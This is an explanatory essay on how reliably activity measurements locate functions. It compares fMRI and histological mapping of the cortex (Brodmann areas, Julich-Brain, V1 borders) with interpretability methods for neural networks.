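# Locating functions in brains and in neural networks: how far activity measurements can be trusted without anatomical ground truth

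## What it means to locate a function in a brain or a network

Functional localisation is the attempt to work out which part of a system does which job. In the human brain, researchers have focused on the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of grey matter that covers the two hemispheres. Interpretability researchers now have a similar aim for artificial neural networks. Much of the evidence in both fields comes from measuring activity. A researcher presents inputs, records which parts respond, and infers what those parts are for.

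Functional imaging can place activity only approximately in the standard anatomical areas of the cortex, because finding the true borders of those areas in any one person requires cutting and staining the tissue and examining it under a microscope. Researchers can't do this to a living volunteer, so most imaging results are never checked against the anatomy they refer to. Interpretability researchers can measure everything inside a network, but they also name parts according to what activates them, and they have no equivalent of stained tissue to check those names against.

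### Cortex, Brodmann areas and fMRI

Most of the cortex has six layers, which differ in the size, density and arrangement of their cell bodies. This pattern, called cytoarchitecture, varies across the cortex, and a layer that is thick in one region may be thin or hard to make out in the next. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used these variations to divide the cortex into numbered areas, and published his map in 1909. Each Brodmann area (BA) therefore has a characteristic cell structure. BA 17, at the back of the brain, is the primary visual cortex, and BAs 44 and 45 in the left frontal lobe make up Broca's region, which neurologists associate with speech. Later anatomists have redrawn and subdivided many of the areas.

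Histology, the study of tissue in stained sections, works at a very fine scale. To build BigBrain, a digital reconstruction of one 65-year-old man's brain, anatomists cut the whole brain into 7,404 sections, each 20 micrometres thick, and stained every section for cell bodies (*The BigBrainWarp toolbox for integration of BigBrain 3D histology with multimodal neuroimaging*).

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much coarser and measures changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygenated blood flows in. This changes the local magnetic field, which the scanner detects. In the typical experiment described in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and then rests again. The researchers compare task with rest separately for each voxel, a small block of tissue that is the unit of a brain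 scan.

On conventional scanners a voxel is usually 2 to 4 millimetres wide, according to *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*. A voxel 2.4 millimetres wide is 120 times as wide as a BigBrain section is thick, and its volume is about 13.8 cubic millimetres. *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2008) gives the average density of human cortex as 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel of that size lying wholly in grey matter would hold roughly 280,000 to 415,000 neurons. It would hold about 690,000 at the density given in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, which is 50,000 per cubic millimetre.

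These estimates are rough, partly because density differs between regions. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, counted cells along one hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman and found about 18,000 neurons per milligram in the prefrontal cortex and 58,000 in the primary visual cortex. Published totals can also be inconsistent. Logothetis reports 5.5 million neurons in a voxel of 55 cubic millimetres, but the density in the same article gives 1.1 to 1.65 million. The larger total appears to be based on the roughly 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortical surface.

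Smaller voxels would not be enough to reveal the borders between cortical areas. In *Cortical Folding Patterns and Predicting Cytoarchitecture*, Fischl, Rajendran and colleagues (2007) point out that the great majority of the features that separate neighbouring areas are invisible at neuroimaging resolutions. A rare exception is a pale stripe within the primary visual cortex. Most imaging papers of the time nevertheless reported results by Brodmann area, and researchers typically chose the area number by comparing their images by eye with Brodmann's drawings. Fischl and colleagues note that this method gives no estimate of the label's precision.

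### Where a region ends and what it does

A single sentence in an imaging paper often makes two different kinds of claim, one about where activity is ("this activity is in BA 44") and one about what the region does ("this region processes grammar"). An anatomist can settle the first, at least in principle, by using stained sections to find the area's border, but cell bodies in dead tissue do not show what the region did in life. Brodmann and the other classical anatomists assumed that differences in structure reflected differences in function. According to *The Comparative Neurology of Neocortical Gyration and the Quest for Functional Specialization*, they left it to later physiological and clinical work to find out which function went with which area.

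Brain imaging is less direct evidence of function than a coloured map of the brain suggests. Logothetis gives several reasons to doubt that activation of an area means it is "truly involved in the task at hand". The blood signal tracks a region's input and internal processing better than its output. In some recordings from monkeys, the blood response stayed at full strength even though the neurons had stopped firing. Attention and arousal can also change the signal, possibly by more than the stimulus does.

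Electrode recordings in monkeys show that most neurons in area V5, a region that responds to movement, respond most strongly to movement in a particular direction. To test whether people also have such direction-selective neurons, researchers had volunteers watch movement in one direction for a long time, after which a still image seems to drift the opposite way. V5 responded more strongly to the still image when this illusion was present, and the researchers took the difference as a sign of direction-selective neurons. But an image that seems to move also attracts attention. When a later team gave volunteers a visual task that kept attention equal in both conditions, the difference disappeared. Human V5 may well contain direction-selective neurons, but the original experiment could not show this, although the location of the activity was not in doubt.

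Many researchers now define a brain region by its response rather than by Brodmann's borders. They find the region with a localiser, a scan that compares responses to one kind of input with responses to a matched control. For example, the fusiform face area consists of the voxels on the lateral fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that respond more to faces than to objects. Such regions lie in roughly the same place in everyone, but their exact position varies too much for anatomical landmarks to locate them, so every participant needs a separate scan. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a localiser that finds 14 widely studied regions in 14 minutes, tested on 20 people.

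The edge of a functional region of this sort is partly a convention. Marvi and colleagues start from a broad search zone for each region and keep the 10% of its voxels with the strongest statistical result. Selectivity fell when they enlarged the selection, and was weak when they included the whole zone. An anatomist looks for a change in cell layers at the edge of BA 17, but this procedure has no equivalent marker.

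### Units, layers and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. In the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the input is a list of numbers, a⁽⁰⁾. Each layer turns the previous list into a new one, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), by a rule that depends on the network's parameters, the numbers set during training. The last list is the output. The intermediate lists are the network's activations, and a unit is one position in such a list.

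A single unit need not carry a single meaning, so researchers also study directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. Suppose that a layer has three units, and that a researcher suspects the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) of marking French text. To read the direction for a given prompt, the researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Four invented prompts might give these values:

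| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Reading on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| French, B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| English, C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| English, D | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

No single unit separates the two languages. Unit 1 has the value 3 for both a French prompt and an English one, and units 2 and 3 have similar overlaps. The direction separates the languages perfectly, but so does the sum of units 1 and 2, which is 6 and 9 for the French prompts and 3 for both English ones. These four prompts cannot show which combination, if either, the network uses later in its calculation, and each might behave differently on a fifth prompt. Joshi and colleagues discuss this as a problem of identifiability, meaning that the evidence may be equally consistent with a whole class of explanations.

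### The comparison and where it breaks

The table below shows roughly how the two fields correspond. An attention head is a part of a layer in a language model that carries information from one word to another, and a circuit is a group of parts that perform a task together.

| Brain | Network | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Unit | Poorly: a voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a unit is one exact number |
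| Cortical area | Component, such as a unit, attention head, direction or circuit | Uncertainly: cell structure marks off the area, while the researcher chooses the kind of component |
| Localiser | Contrast set: inputs with some property, and matched inputs without it | Closely: both rest on a difference in response |
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation, switching a component off | Partly: the rest of the system may compensate in either case |
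| Histology | None | |

Much of the difficulty with fMRI comes from its coarse, indirect signal. Neural networks do not have this problem, as the first row shows, because anyone who has the parameters can compute every activation for any input and read every connection. Better recording will therefore not solve the problems of interpretability.

Studies of brains and of neural networks both infer function from selective responses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine this inference in both fields in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task they were trained on. In both cases, the presence of information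 does not establish that the system uses it.

The natural next test is to switch a component off, which is much easier in a network than in a person. Unlike recording, this shows whether behaviour depends on the component, but the result still needs interpreting. Hu and colleagues describe work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted song at once, while permanently damaging it caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream. In language models, later components can partly make up for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that researchers in both fields often treat finding a part with a causal effect as an explanation of how the part works.

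The last row of the table shows the more serious gap. An anatomist can use a microscope to identify BA 17 as one area without knowing what activates it. Joshi and colleagues write that interpretability "lacks true concept labels", and researchers also have not agreed on what a network's parts are. They must decide whether to study units, heads, directions or circuits before they begin, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a wrong assumption at this stage will make the analysis fail. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat this choice as a hypothesis to test.

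A network's layers and heads have exact borders, but engineers fix them before training, and training need not put one function inside each. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. An explanation of the network therefore need not treat each head as a distinct part. Hu and colleagues also cite units with a recognisable meaning whose manipulation changed what the network did, so single units are sometimes the right choice.

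### Three measures of reliability

A method's reliability depends on the kind of check it has passed. Three checks apply to both brains and networks, and a method that does well on one can fail another or remain untested on the others.

The most demanding test of a claim to have located a function is whether it agrees with a standard that does not depend on the activity used to make the claim. For a cortical border, that standard is histology, and agreement can be measured as the distance in millimetres between the predicted border and the one in the stained tissue. For a neural network, such a standard exists only where someone deliberately built the parts in.

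Repeatability is easier to obtain. A researcher runs the method twice and checks whether it picks out the same thing. Marvi and colleagues use the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of voxels shared by the two selections, divided by the sum of their sizes. If each run selects 100 voxels and 60 appear in both, the coefficient is 2 × 60 / 200, or 0.6. A high value rules out a good deal of noise, but a method with a constant bias will produce the same error each time. The V5 experiment might have given the same result many times as long as nobody controlled attention.

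The remaining check is performance on held-out data, which were not used to select the region, unit or direction. In any one scan, some voxels will respond more to faces than to objects by chance. A researcher who picks the strongest voxels and reports their response from the same scan counts that chance difference as evidence. Marvi and colleagues selected voxels from the odd-numbered runs and measured them in the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. They call selectivity in held-out data the "ultimate test" of a localiser. It is a good test of whether the response is real, but it uses the same kind of contrast as the selection, so it cannot show whether that contrast measures attention rather than face processing.

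In their results, the new localiser and the standard ones picked out overlapping but different sets of voxels, and two halves of the same localiser agreed better than two different localisers did. Yet the regions were equally selective in held-out data whichever localiser had defined them. Two researchers could therefore draw the fusiform face area differently in the same person, and both regions could pass the held-out test.

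## Brodmann's map and its successors: how reliable histology itself is

Checking an imaging result against histology assumes that the histological borders are right. Brodmann placed his by eye. He stained sections of cortex with a dye that colours cell bodies, looked under a microscope for places where the layers changed, and drew the resulting areas on outline views of a hemisphere. According to *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics*, he examined more than 60 mammalian species. His numbering runs to 52, but some numbers belong to areas he found only in other animals, and *Pioneers of modern brain research* puts the human total at 43. In the same decade, the anatomist Alfred Campbell identified 14 areas and Grafton Elliot Smith identified 50.

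Even the number of cortical layers was partly a choice. *Interpretable machine learning approach for neuron-centric analysis of human cortical cytoarchitecture* notes that researchers before Brodmann had counted from four to seven. The six-layer scheme in general use today follows Brodmann.

### What the 1909 map leaves out

Caspers, Zilles and colleagues (2012) list several faults of the classical maps in *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas*. The maps are flat, schematic drawings that rarely show the inside of the folds, where most of the cortex lies. They give no coordinates and no measure of how an area's size or position varies between people. The anatomists also chose the borders by subjective criteria.

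Imaging researchers still needed coordinates, so for years they looked up their activations in a three-dimensional version of Brodmann's map that Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published in 1988. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser (2024), in *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, judge that version too imprecise for fMRI. This is unsurprising, since converting a drawing to three dimensions cannot supply measurements the drawing lacked. Brodmann had claimed less for his maps than later users assumed. Haueis (2012), in *The fuzzy brain*, quotes his advice to treat them only as "a tool for orientation".

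Other researchers also could not check Brodmann's map against his evidence. Gerhardt von Bonin and Percival Bailey, who mapped the macaque cortex in the 1940s, complained that his human map had been copied everywhere although he had never published the data behind it. They based their own work on the 1925 map by Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas, which came with a detailed description.

### Sharp borders and gradual ones

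Anatomists also disagreed about whether cortical areas have exact borders. In a 1907 passage reproduced in *Myelin and Modeling*, Elliot Smith wrote that cortical structure changes "with the utmost abruptness" and told doubters to cut a fresh brain and look. In 1946 Karl Lashley and George Clark used the cortex of spider monkeys to question whether different observers would draw the same areas. Bailey and von Bonin went further in 1951 and held, in Haueis's summary, that cell structure varies too much to justify any sharp boundary in the human cortex.

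Haueis considers that conclusion too radical because some areas, such as the primary visual cortex, have clear edges. Others, such as BA 4, the primary motor cortex, do not. BA 4 contains unusually large neurons called Betz cells, which become more widely spaced towards the neighbouring BA 6. A few lie outside BA 4, so their presence alone does not determine where the area ends. In the prefrontal cortex, later anatomists had to introduce a transitional area, 9/46, because the tissue there has a pale band in layer V like that of area 9 and a distinct layer IV like that of area 46. Haueis argues that such cases differ from ordinary measurement error. A better microscope would show the gradual change more clearly but would not reveal a sharp boundary.

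In *Comparison of histological delineations of medial temporal lobe cortices* (Wuestefeld, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024), four anatomists from different laboratories marked borders on the same stained sections from three human temporal lobes, using 15 or 16 sections per specimen, 5 mm apart. They agreed well on the entorhinal cortex, an area beside the hippocampus with conspicuous islands of large cells in its second layer, and fairly well on the adjoining BA 35. They agreed less on BA 36, and least on the parahippocampal cortex further back. Three extended BA 36 only as far as the outer bank of a groove called the collateral sulcus, while the fourth continued it across the whole fusiform gyrus.

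Some of this disagreement was about names. In several cases one anatomist's BA 35b, a subdivision of BA 35, covered almost the same tissue as another's BA 36. The rest came mainly from places where the cell layers change gradually, where the cortex bends at the bottom of a groove, or where the section was cut at an awkward angle. Wuestefeld and colleagues conclude that this region has "no single neuroanatomical ground truth". They compared the borders by inspection and deliberately gave no agreement score, so their result can't be converted into millimetres. Three of the anatomists had discussed their borders at a meeting before the final versions, which may have made those borders more alike. But conditions were also harder than usual, because one specimen had severe degeneration and three of the anatomists started with only the widely spaced sections.

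### Measuring the layers instead of judging them

Researchers in Düsseldorf and Jülich, Germany, developed a procedure for locating the borders between cortical areas with a statistical test rather than by eye. Caspers and colleagues applied it to part of the fusiform gyrus in ten brains, in the following steps.

1. They scanned each brain with MRI to record its shape, embedded it in paraffin and cut it into sections 20 micrometres thick. They stained every 15th section for cell bodies and analysed every 60th, which left 1.2 mm between analysed sections.
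2. They photographed the chosen region through a microscope at about one micrometre per pixel. For each square of 20 by 20 micrometres they calculated the grey-level index (GLI), the percentage of the tissue volume that cell bodies occupy. A GLI of 20% means that nerve fibres, blood vessels and other material fill the remaining 80%.
3. They read the GLI along lines that cross the cortex at right angles to the layers, from the bottom of layer I to the white matter. Each line gives a profile, a curve of cell density against depth. They rescaled every profile to the same length, so that differences in cortical thickness would not count.
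4. They reduced each profile to ten numbers. Five describe the curve: its mean, the depth of its centre of gravity, its standard deviation, its skewness (how lopsided it is) and its kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The other five are the same measures taken from the curve's slope.
5. They compared two neighbouring blocks of profiles, moved the pair one position along the cortex and compared again. The measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to the normal spread of the data.
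6. They looked for peaks in this distance and tested each with Hotelling's T² test, which asks whether two groups differ on several measures at once. A Bonferroni correction made the test stricter to allow for the many positions examined. They repeated the analysis with blocks of 8 to 24 profiles, and accepted a border only if it stayed in place across several block sizes and appeared at a comparable site in adjacent sections.

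The squared distance is D² = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂), where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average feature lists of the two blocks and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how far they vary together. For two blocks of b profiles each, Hotelling's statistic is T² = (b/2)D².

An invented example with two features instead of ten shows how a peak arises. Suppose a border lies at position 100 along a strip of cortex. Profiles to its left have a mean GLI of 16% and a centre of gravity at 50% of the cortical depth, and those to its right have values of 19% and 48%. Both features vary independently between profiles, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. When two blocks of 20 profiles meet at the border, D² = 3² + 2² = 13, and D is about 3.6. If the meeting point moves ten profiles to the right, half of the left-hand block comes from the second area. The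 difference between the averages halves, and so does D if the spread stays the same.

| Position where the blocks meet | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance D | 0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 |

With 100 positions to test, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. For blocks of 20, any D above about 1.4 is significant at that threshold. Every position from 88 to 112 would qualify, so the procedure takes only the peak as the border.

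Using different block sizes helps to remove false borders. If a staining fault gives eight neighbouring profiles the values of the second area, it fills a whole block of eight, and D reaches 3.6, well above the 2.8 required at that size. The fault fills only a third of a block of 24, so D is 1.2, just under the required 1.24. The true border gives 3.6 at both sizes. However, a real area only eight profiles wide would give the same results as the fault, and only its reappearance in adjacent sections could distinguish the two.

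If the same change were gradual, spread evenly over 80 profiles, two adjacent blocks of 20 would differ by only a quarter of the total, and D would be about 0.9. The test would detect no border, even though the tissue at the two ends would differ just as much. Because the procedure detects abrupt borders reliably but is likely to miss gradual ones, it does not settle the dispute between Elliot Smith and Bailey.

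The method is also only partly "observer-independent", as it is usually described. The test replaces the observer's judgment about exactly where along the cortex a change occurs, but Caspers and colleagues still chose the region to examine, drew the inner and outer limits of the cortex interactively, and traced the accepted borders through the reconstructed brains by hand.

Borders found in cell structure have some independent support. *Multimodal mapping and analysis of the cyto- and receptorarchitecture* reports that, in the hippocampus, the densities of several neurotransmitter receptors changed at the borders between areas. Receptor differences also divided some of those areas further. Receptor measurements require deep-frozen tissue and the cell-structure maps require tissue fixed in formalin, so researchers cannot yet do both full analyses on the same brain.

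### Julich-Brain

The main product of this work is Julich-Brain, a three-dimensional atlas of cell structure. Each area is based on ten brains, and the whole atlas on more than 24,000 sections, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *A centerpiece of EBRAINS’ human brain atlas is presented in “Science”* (2020). The latest numbered release, 3.1, contains 227 areas, according to *New release of the Julich-Brain Atlas adds 52 new maps* from EBRAINS, the European research infrastructure that hosts the atlas. This count includes structures below the cortex, so it is not directly comparable with Brodmann's 43. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser estimate that about 80% of the cortical surface has a map so far.

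Dickscheid, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Siibra*, estimate that mapping one area takes one scientist about a year, which would make the present atlas more than two centuries of individual work. Deep learning now speeds up the mapping of sections between those an anatomist has marked, but some mapping still depends on the eye. For the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure deep in the brain, anatomists required each visual criterion to be recognisable on at least five consecutive sections (*Organization, fine structure, and stereotaxic maps of the human Bed nucleus*).

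To combine the ten brains, the researchers warp each one to a common template and count how often an area occupies each point. A point that falls within the area in seven of the ten brains gets a value of 70%. The map therefore shows variation between brains, which Brodmann's drawing did not, but ten brains give only a rough estimate of it. Even if the donors were a random sample of the population, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true proportion from about 35% to 93%. The donors in Caspers and colleagues' study were 37 to 85 years old, whereas many imaging studies recruit students.

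A probabilistic map also relies on histology from people other than the one in the scanner. The fMRI software package AFNI made Julich-Brain its default atlas in 2025, as Zeiss reports in *Jülich Brain Atlas becomes new Default-Atlas in AFNI*, so many researchers now get a Julich-Brain label for an activation automatically. The label is a good guide to the scanned person's anatomy where areas follow the folds closely, as in the primary visual cortex, but a weaker one for areas as variable as BAs 44 and 45.

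### Two maps with 180 areas each

If the cortex has one true set of areas, maps made by different methods should converge on it. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser each helped to make a map with 180 areas per hemisphere, and in 2024 they compared the two. Glasser's map, from 2016, is based on MRI scans of 210 young adults. Its borders lie where cortical thickness, connections, function or the amount of myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, changes sharply. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* (Nieuwenhuys and Broere, 2023) presents the other map, which draws on decades of myelin-stained sections from the school of Oskar and Cécile Vogt, in whose laboratory Brodmann had worked.

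The equal totals turned out to mean little. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser found 61 places where the maps corresponded, but only 33 of these matched one area to one area. That is 18% of the areas in either map. In the other 28, at least one side of the match was a group of areas. Agreement also varied greatly by region:

| Region | Areas in the myelin-based map | Areas in the MRI-based map | Agreement |
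|---|---|---|---|
| Strip behind the central sulcus (touch) | 4 | 4 | All four match singly |
| Brodmann's area 19 (vision) | 17 | 13 | One single match |
| Auditory cortex | 14 | 5 | Match only as groups |

The temporal lobe yielded just two correspondences, both between groups of areas. Brodmann drew BA 19 as a single area, whereas both modern maps divide it into more than a dozen, and their divisions scarcely match.

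It is hard to say how much of this reflects real uncertainty about the cortex. The researchers had no digital surface version of the myelin-based map, so they sat side by side and compared pictures, relying mainly on the relative position of the areas. They did not estimate how many matches two unrelated maps would produce by chance, and each had a map of his own in the comparison. Other weaknesses would have hidden real matches. The Vogt school studied few brains, whose peculiarities may have entered the map, and Nieuwenhuys and Glasser no longer trust part of its frontal lobe. The classical anatomists also seem to have missed a heavily myelinated patch near the border between the parietal and occipital lobes, possibly because each of them studied a single lobe. The 18% is therefore a poor estimate of the agreement a careful digital comparison would find, but it does show that nobody can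 yet treat all the borders in an existing whole-cortex map as established.

### Imaging tissue structure directly

Scans that show the cell layers could help get around the shortage of histology. Pas, Saleem and colleagues (2024) tried this on one preserved macaque brain in *Direct segmentation of cortical cytoarchitectonic domains using ultra-high-resolution whole-brain diffusion MRI*. Diffusion MRI measures how water molecules move through tissue, which depends on the size, shape and packing of cells. The voxels were 0.2 mm wide, a twelfth as wide as a 2.4 mm fMRI voxel. A computer sorted about 2.3 million cortical voxels per hemisphere into 14 types using only their diffusion properties, not their locations. The types nevertheless formed continuous bands resembling cortical layers, and the bands changed at what looked like the borders between areas.

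The team then cut and stained the same brain, and an anatomist who had not seen the scans marked the borders. On the walls of the folds, the diffusion borders were closer to the anatomist's than borders transferred from a standard macaque atlas were. Both methods did well at the crests and bottoms of folds. The diffusion result is encouraging because the anatomist had used that same atlas for orientation, which if anything should have favoured the atlas. But Pas and colleagues showed this on selected sections and gave no average error for the whole cortex. The scanning also took more than nine days (112 diffusion images at two hours each), which is too long for a living person to lie still.

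In living people, researchers have to use coarser measures. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior*, analyzed the thickness of the visual cortex and a myelin-sensitive ratio of two standard MRI signals in 1,070 young adults. Two patterns explained more than half of the variation across the visual cortex. The first rises steadily with distance from the primary visual cortex, and it correlated at 0.66 with the size of receptive fields, the parts of the visual scene to which each location responds. The second rises and falls several times within the visual cortex, and adding it to the first made individual areas easier to tell apart. In a comparison with cell density in BigBrain, the first pattern corresponded mainly to layers III and IV and the second to layer I.

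The correlation with receptive fields is weaker evidence than it appears, because distance from the fold that contains the primary visual cortex accounts for 57% of the first pattern, and receptive fields are known to grow with distance from that area. A prediction provided stronger evidence. The second pattern has low points near known clusters of visual maps, and another in the anterior temporal lobe, where nobody had described such a cluster. Chen and colleagues scanned 21 more people and found an orderly response to visual position there, although they say that finer measurements must show whether it is a true map. The patterns are smooth and do not supply borders between areas. Chen and colleagues present them as a complement to the classical areas, describing how those areas relate to one another.

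### Where function does not follow the tissue

Borders drawn from imaging can also fit brain activity better than borders drawn from histology. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An integrated resource for functional and structural connectivity of the marmoset brain*, recorded resting fMRI from 39 awake marmosets and divided each hemisphere into 96 parcels by grouping parts of the cortex that were active together. To score the map, they compared pairs of points the same distance apart and subtracted the similarity of pairs that straddled a border from that of pairs within one parcel. The functional map scored 0.033, and the Paxinos atlas, which is based on histology, scored 0.018. In two animals that watched a film, the edges of the visual activation were also closer to the functional borders than to the atlas borders.

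The scoring favoured the functional map because it used the same kind of signal that the researchers had used to draw the map. The film result is less circular, but it has a simpler explanation than a fault in the histology. The film filled only the central part of the animals' view, while the primary visual cortex represents all of it, so the activation stopped partway through the area, where no change in the cell layers would be expected. Tian and colleagues also fitted the functional map to each animal but used a standard atlas for the histology, so they never tested the animals' own anatomical borders. They state that their parcels do not follow areas of cell structure and probably reflect a different kind of unit.

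Even a border that appears in both tissue and function may not fall in the same place in each. Researchers can locate the edge of the mouse's primary visual cortex in stained tissue, or by finding the line where the map of the visual field reverses direction. In *An extended retinotopic map of mouse cortex*, the functional edge lay consistently closer to the midline than the tissue edge with each of three methods. The tissue border may mark some other functional change, such as the limit of the region that receives input from both eyes.

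Histology is therefore a strong standard only for locating abrupt changes in cell structure in the brain that the anatomist cut. An imaging method that misses such a border by 10 mm is wrong about the anatomy, but a front-to-back miss of less than a millimetre means little when the analysed sections are 1.2 mm apart. Where the layers change gradually, one anatomist's line is a weak standard, and a fair test would compare the imaging result with the range of lines that several anatomists draw. Stained tissue also does not show what an area does, so a functional region that crosses a histological border is not necessarily a mistake.

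## Primary visual cortex: where imaging comes closest to histology

The primary visual cortex (BA 17, usually called V1 in imaging research) is the best place to compare imaging with histology, because it has a clear border in both tissue and activity. A stripe of myelinated nerve fibres, the stria of Gennari, runs through layer IV and stops where V1 ends. According to *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex*, the border is also easy to see with many molecular markers and in sections stained for cell bodies, where V1's layer IV is unusually thick.

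V1 also contains an orderly map of the visual field. Doctors worked out its layout in the early twentieth century by comparing soldiers' head wounds with the parts of the visual field they could no longer see (Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett, 2025, *Human retinotopic mapping*). V1 lies in and around the calcarine sulcus, a deep groove on the inner face of each hemisphere. The centre of gaze maps to the back tip of the brain, and the edge of the visual field maps further forward. The horizontal midline runs along the depths of the groove, and the vertical midline lies on the border with the neighbouring area, V2.

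V2's map is a mirror image of V1's. A line drawn across the cortex from the depths of the groove might pass through places that respond to stimuli at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees from the horizontal, and then at 60 and 30 degrees again. The border between V1 and V2 is where the sequence reverses. To find it with fMRI, researchers ask a volunteer to stare at the centre of a screen while a patterned wedge rotates around it. Each voxel responds once per turn, when the wedge crosses its part of the view, so the timing of the response gives the angle. Expanding rings give the distance from the centre in the same way. The location of the reversal depends little on a chosen threshold, unlike the edge of the fusiform face area.

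Neither edge is fully visible in a living person. *Identification of the ventral occipital visual field maps in the human brain* notes that fMRI usually misses the part of the border that represents the outermost part of the visual field, because the display in the scanner covers too little of that field. In *Quantitative T1 mapping using multi-slice multi-shot inversion recovery EPI*, the stripe appeared only here and there in a standard type of scan, even with a powerful 7-tesla magnet.

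### Aligning brains by their folds

The whole stripe does show up in preserved brains, which can be scanned for many hours. Hinds, Rajendran and colleagues (*Accurate prediction of V1 location from cortical folds*, 2007) scanned ten left and ten right hemispheres at 7 tesla for between 3 and 36 hours each, with voxels 0.17 to 0.25 mm wide. Several hemispheres came from people with Alzheimer's or Huntington's disease. The team traced the end of the stripe by hand, recorded each hemisphere's shape from a coarser scan, and then aligned the hemispheres.

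1. They built a digital model of the surface beneath the grey matter and inflated it until the folds smoothed out. Points in grooves move outwards during inflation and points on ridges move inwards, so each point's movement records the depth of the fold there.
2. They transferred these depths to a sphere.
3. They shifted and stretched the points on the sphere until the pattern of folds matched the average pattern for the group.
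4. They carried each V1 outline along with its surface and made a probabilistic map from each set of ten.

In the third step, the computer minimises J = Jₚ + λ_A J_A + λ_d J_d + λ_T J_T. Jₚ is the mismatch between the folds, J_A and J_d measure how much the stretching distorts areas and distances, and J_T penalises the surface crossing over itself. Larger values of λ_A and λ_d make the surface stiffer. The formula does not include the V1 outlines, so any agreement between the outlines afterwards has to come from the folds.

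The region shared by all ten left hemispheres was 70.6% of V1's average area, and for the right hemispheres it was 58.5%. An earlier team had shifted, rotated and scaled ten whole brains to fit one another and found an overlap of 0.13%.

The contrast is partly due to tuning. Hinds and colleagues tried 36 combinations of λ_A and λ_d and kept those that aligned V1 best in these same hemispheres. With the software's usual settings, the overlaps were 52.1% and 47.0%. Rotating the spheres without stretching them gave 28.8% and 22.7%, still far more than 0.13%.

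To estimate the error at the border, the team blurred each V1 outline until it resembled the group average and recorded the width of the blur. The width was 4.7 mm in the left hemisphere and 5.4 mm in the right, although a table in the same article gives 5.28 and 5.55 mm. These figures measure how much the border varies between people after alignment, which is not quite the same as the distance between a predicted border and a real one.

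A previous study concluded that V1's border has no consistent relationship with the folds. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the earlier study compared the border with individual folds, whereas they used the whole folding pattern. They also concede that an area as large as V1 can overlap well even if its edge varies considerably.

### Measuring border error in millimetres

Fischl and colleagues measured the edges directly in ten brains whose borders anatomists had already located with the grey-level-index procedure. They studied eight areas: BAs 17 and 18 (vision), 2 (touch), 4a and 4p (two divisions of the primary motor cortex), 6 (planning of movement), and 44 and 45. They had only eight brains for 4a, 4p and 6. They aligned the folds using the settings that had worked best for V1 in the other set of hemispheres, without further adjustment.

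Their measure was a modified Hausdorff distance. To compare two brains, they projected the border of an area in one brain onto the surface of the other. For each point on the first border they found the nearest point on the second, and then averaged the distances:

D(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the points on border A, and the bⱼ are the points on border B. If five points on A lie 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 mm from their nearest points on B, the result is 15/5 = 3 mm. The ordinary Hausdorff distance would be the largest of these distances, 7 mm.

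Unlike the Dice coefficient, this distance does not favour large areas. Suppose a prediction places two strips of cortex 3 mm too far to one side. If one strip is 60 mm wide and the other is 10 mm wide, their Dice coefficients are 0.95 and 0.70, although the error is the same.

The shape of an area still affects D. If a 40 by 10 mm rectangle slides 5 mm sideways, D is 4 mm. If it slides 5 mm lengthways, D is only 1 mm, because most of each long side still overlaps its original position. A long, thin area such as 4a can therefore have a low D even when its displacement is larger.

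BA 17 had the smallest error, with a median of about 2.7 mm in both hemispheres. The four areas that Fischl and colleagues treat as primary (17, 2, 4a and 4p) averaged about 3.7 mm, which implies roughly 4 mm for the three besides BA 17. The error for BAs 44 and 45 was 7 mm in the left hemisphere and 9 mm in the right. All these figures compare one person's border with another's, so a prediction based on the whole group might be slightly more accurate.

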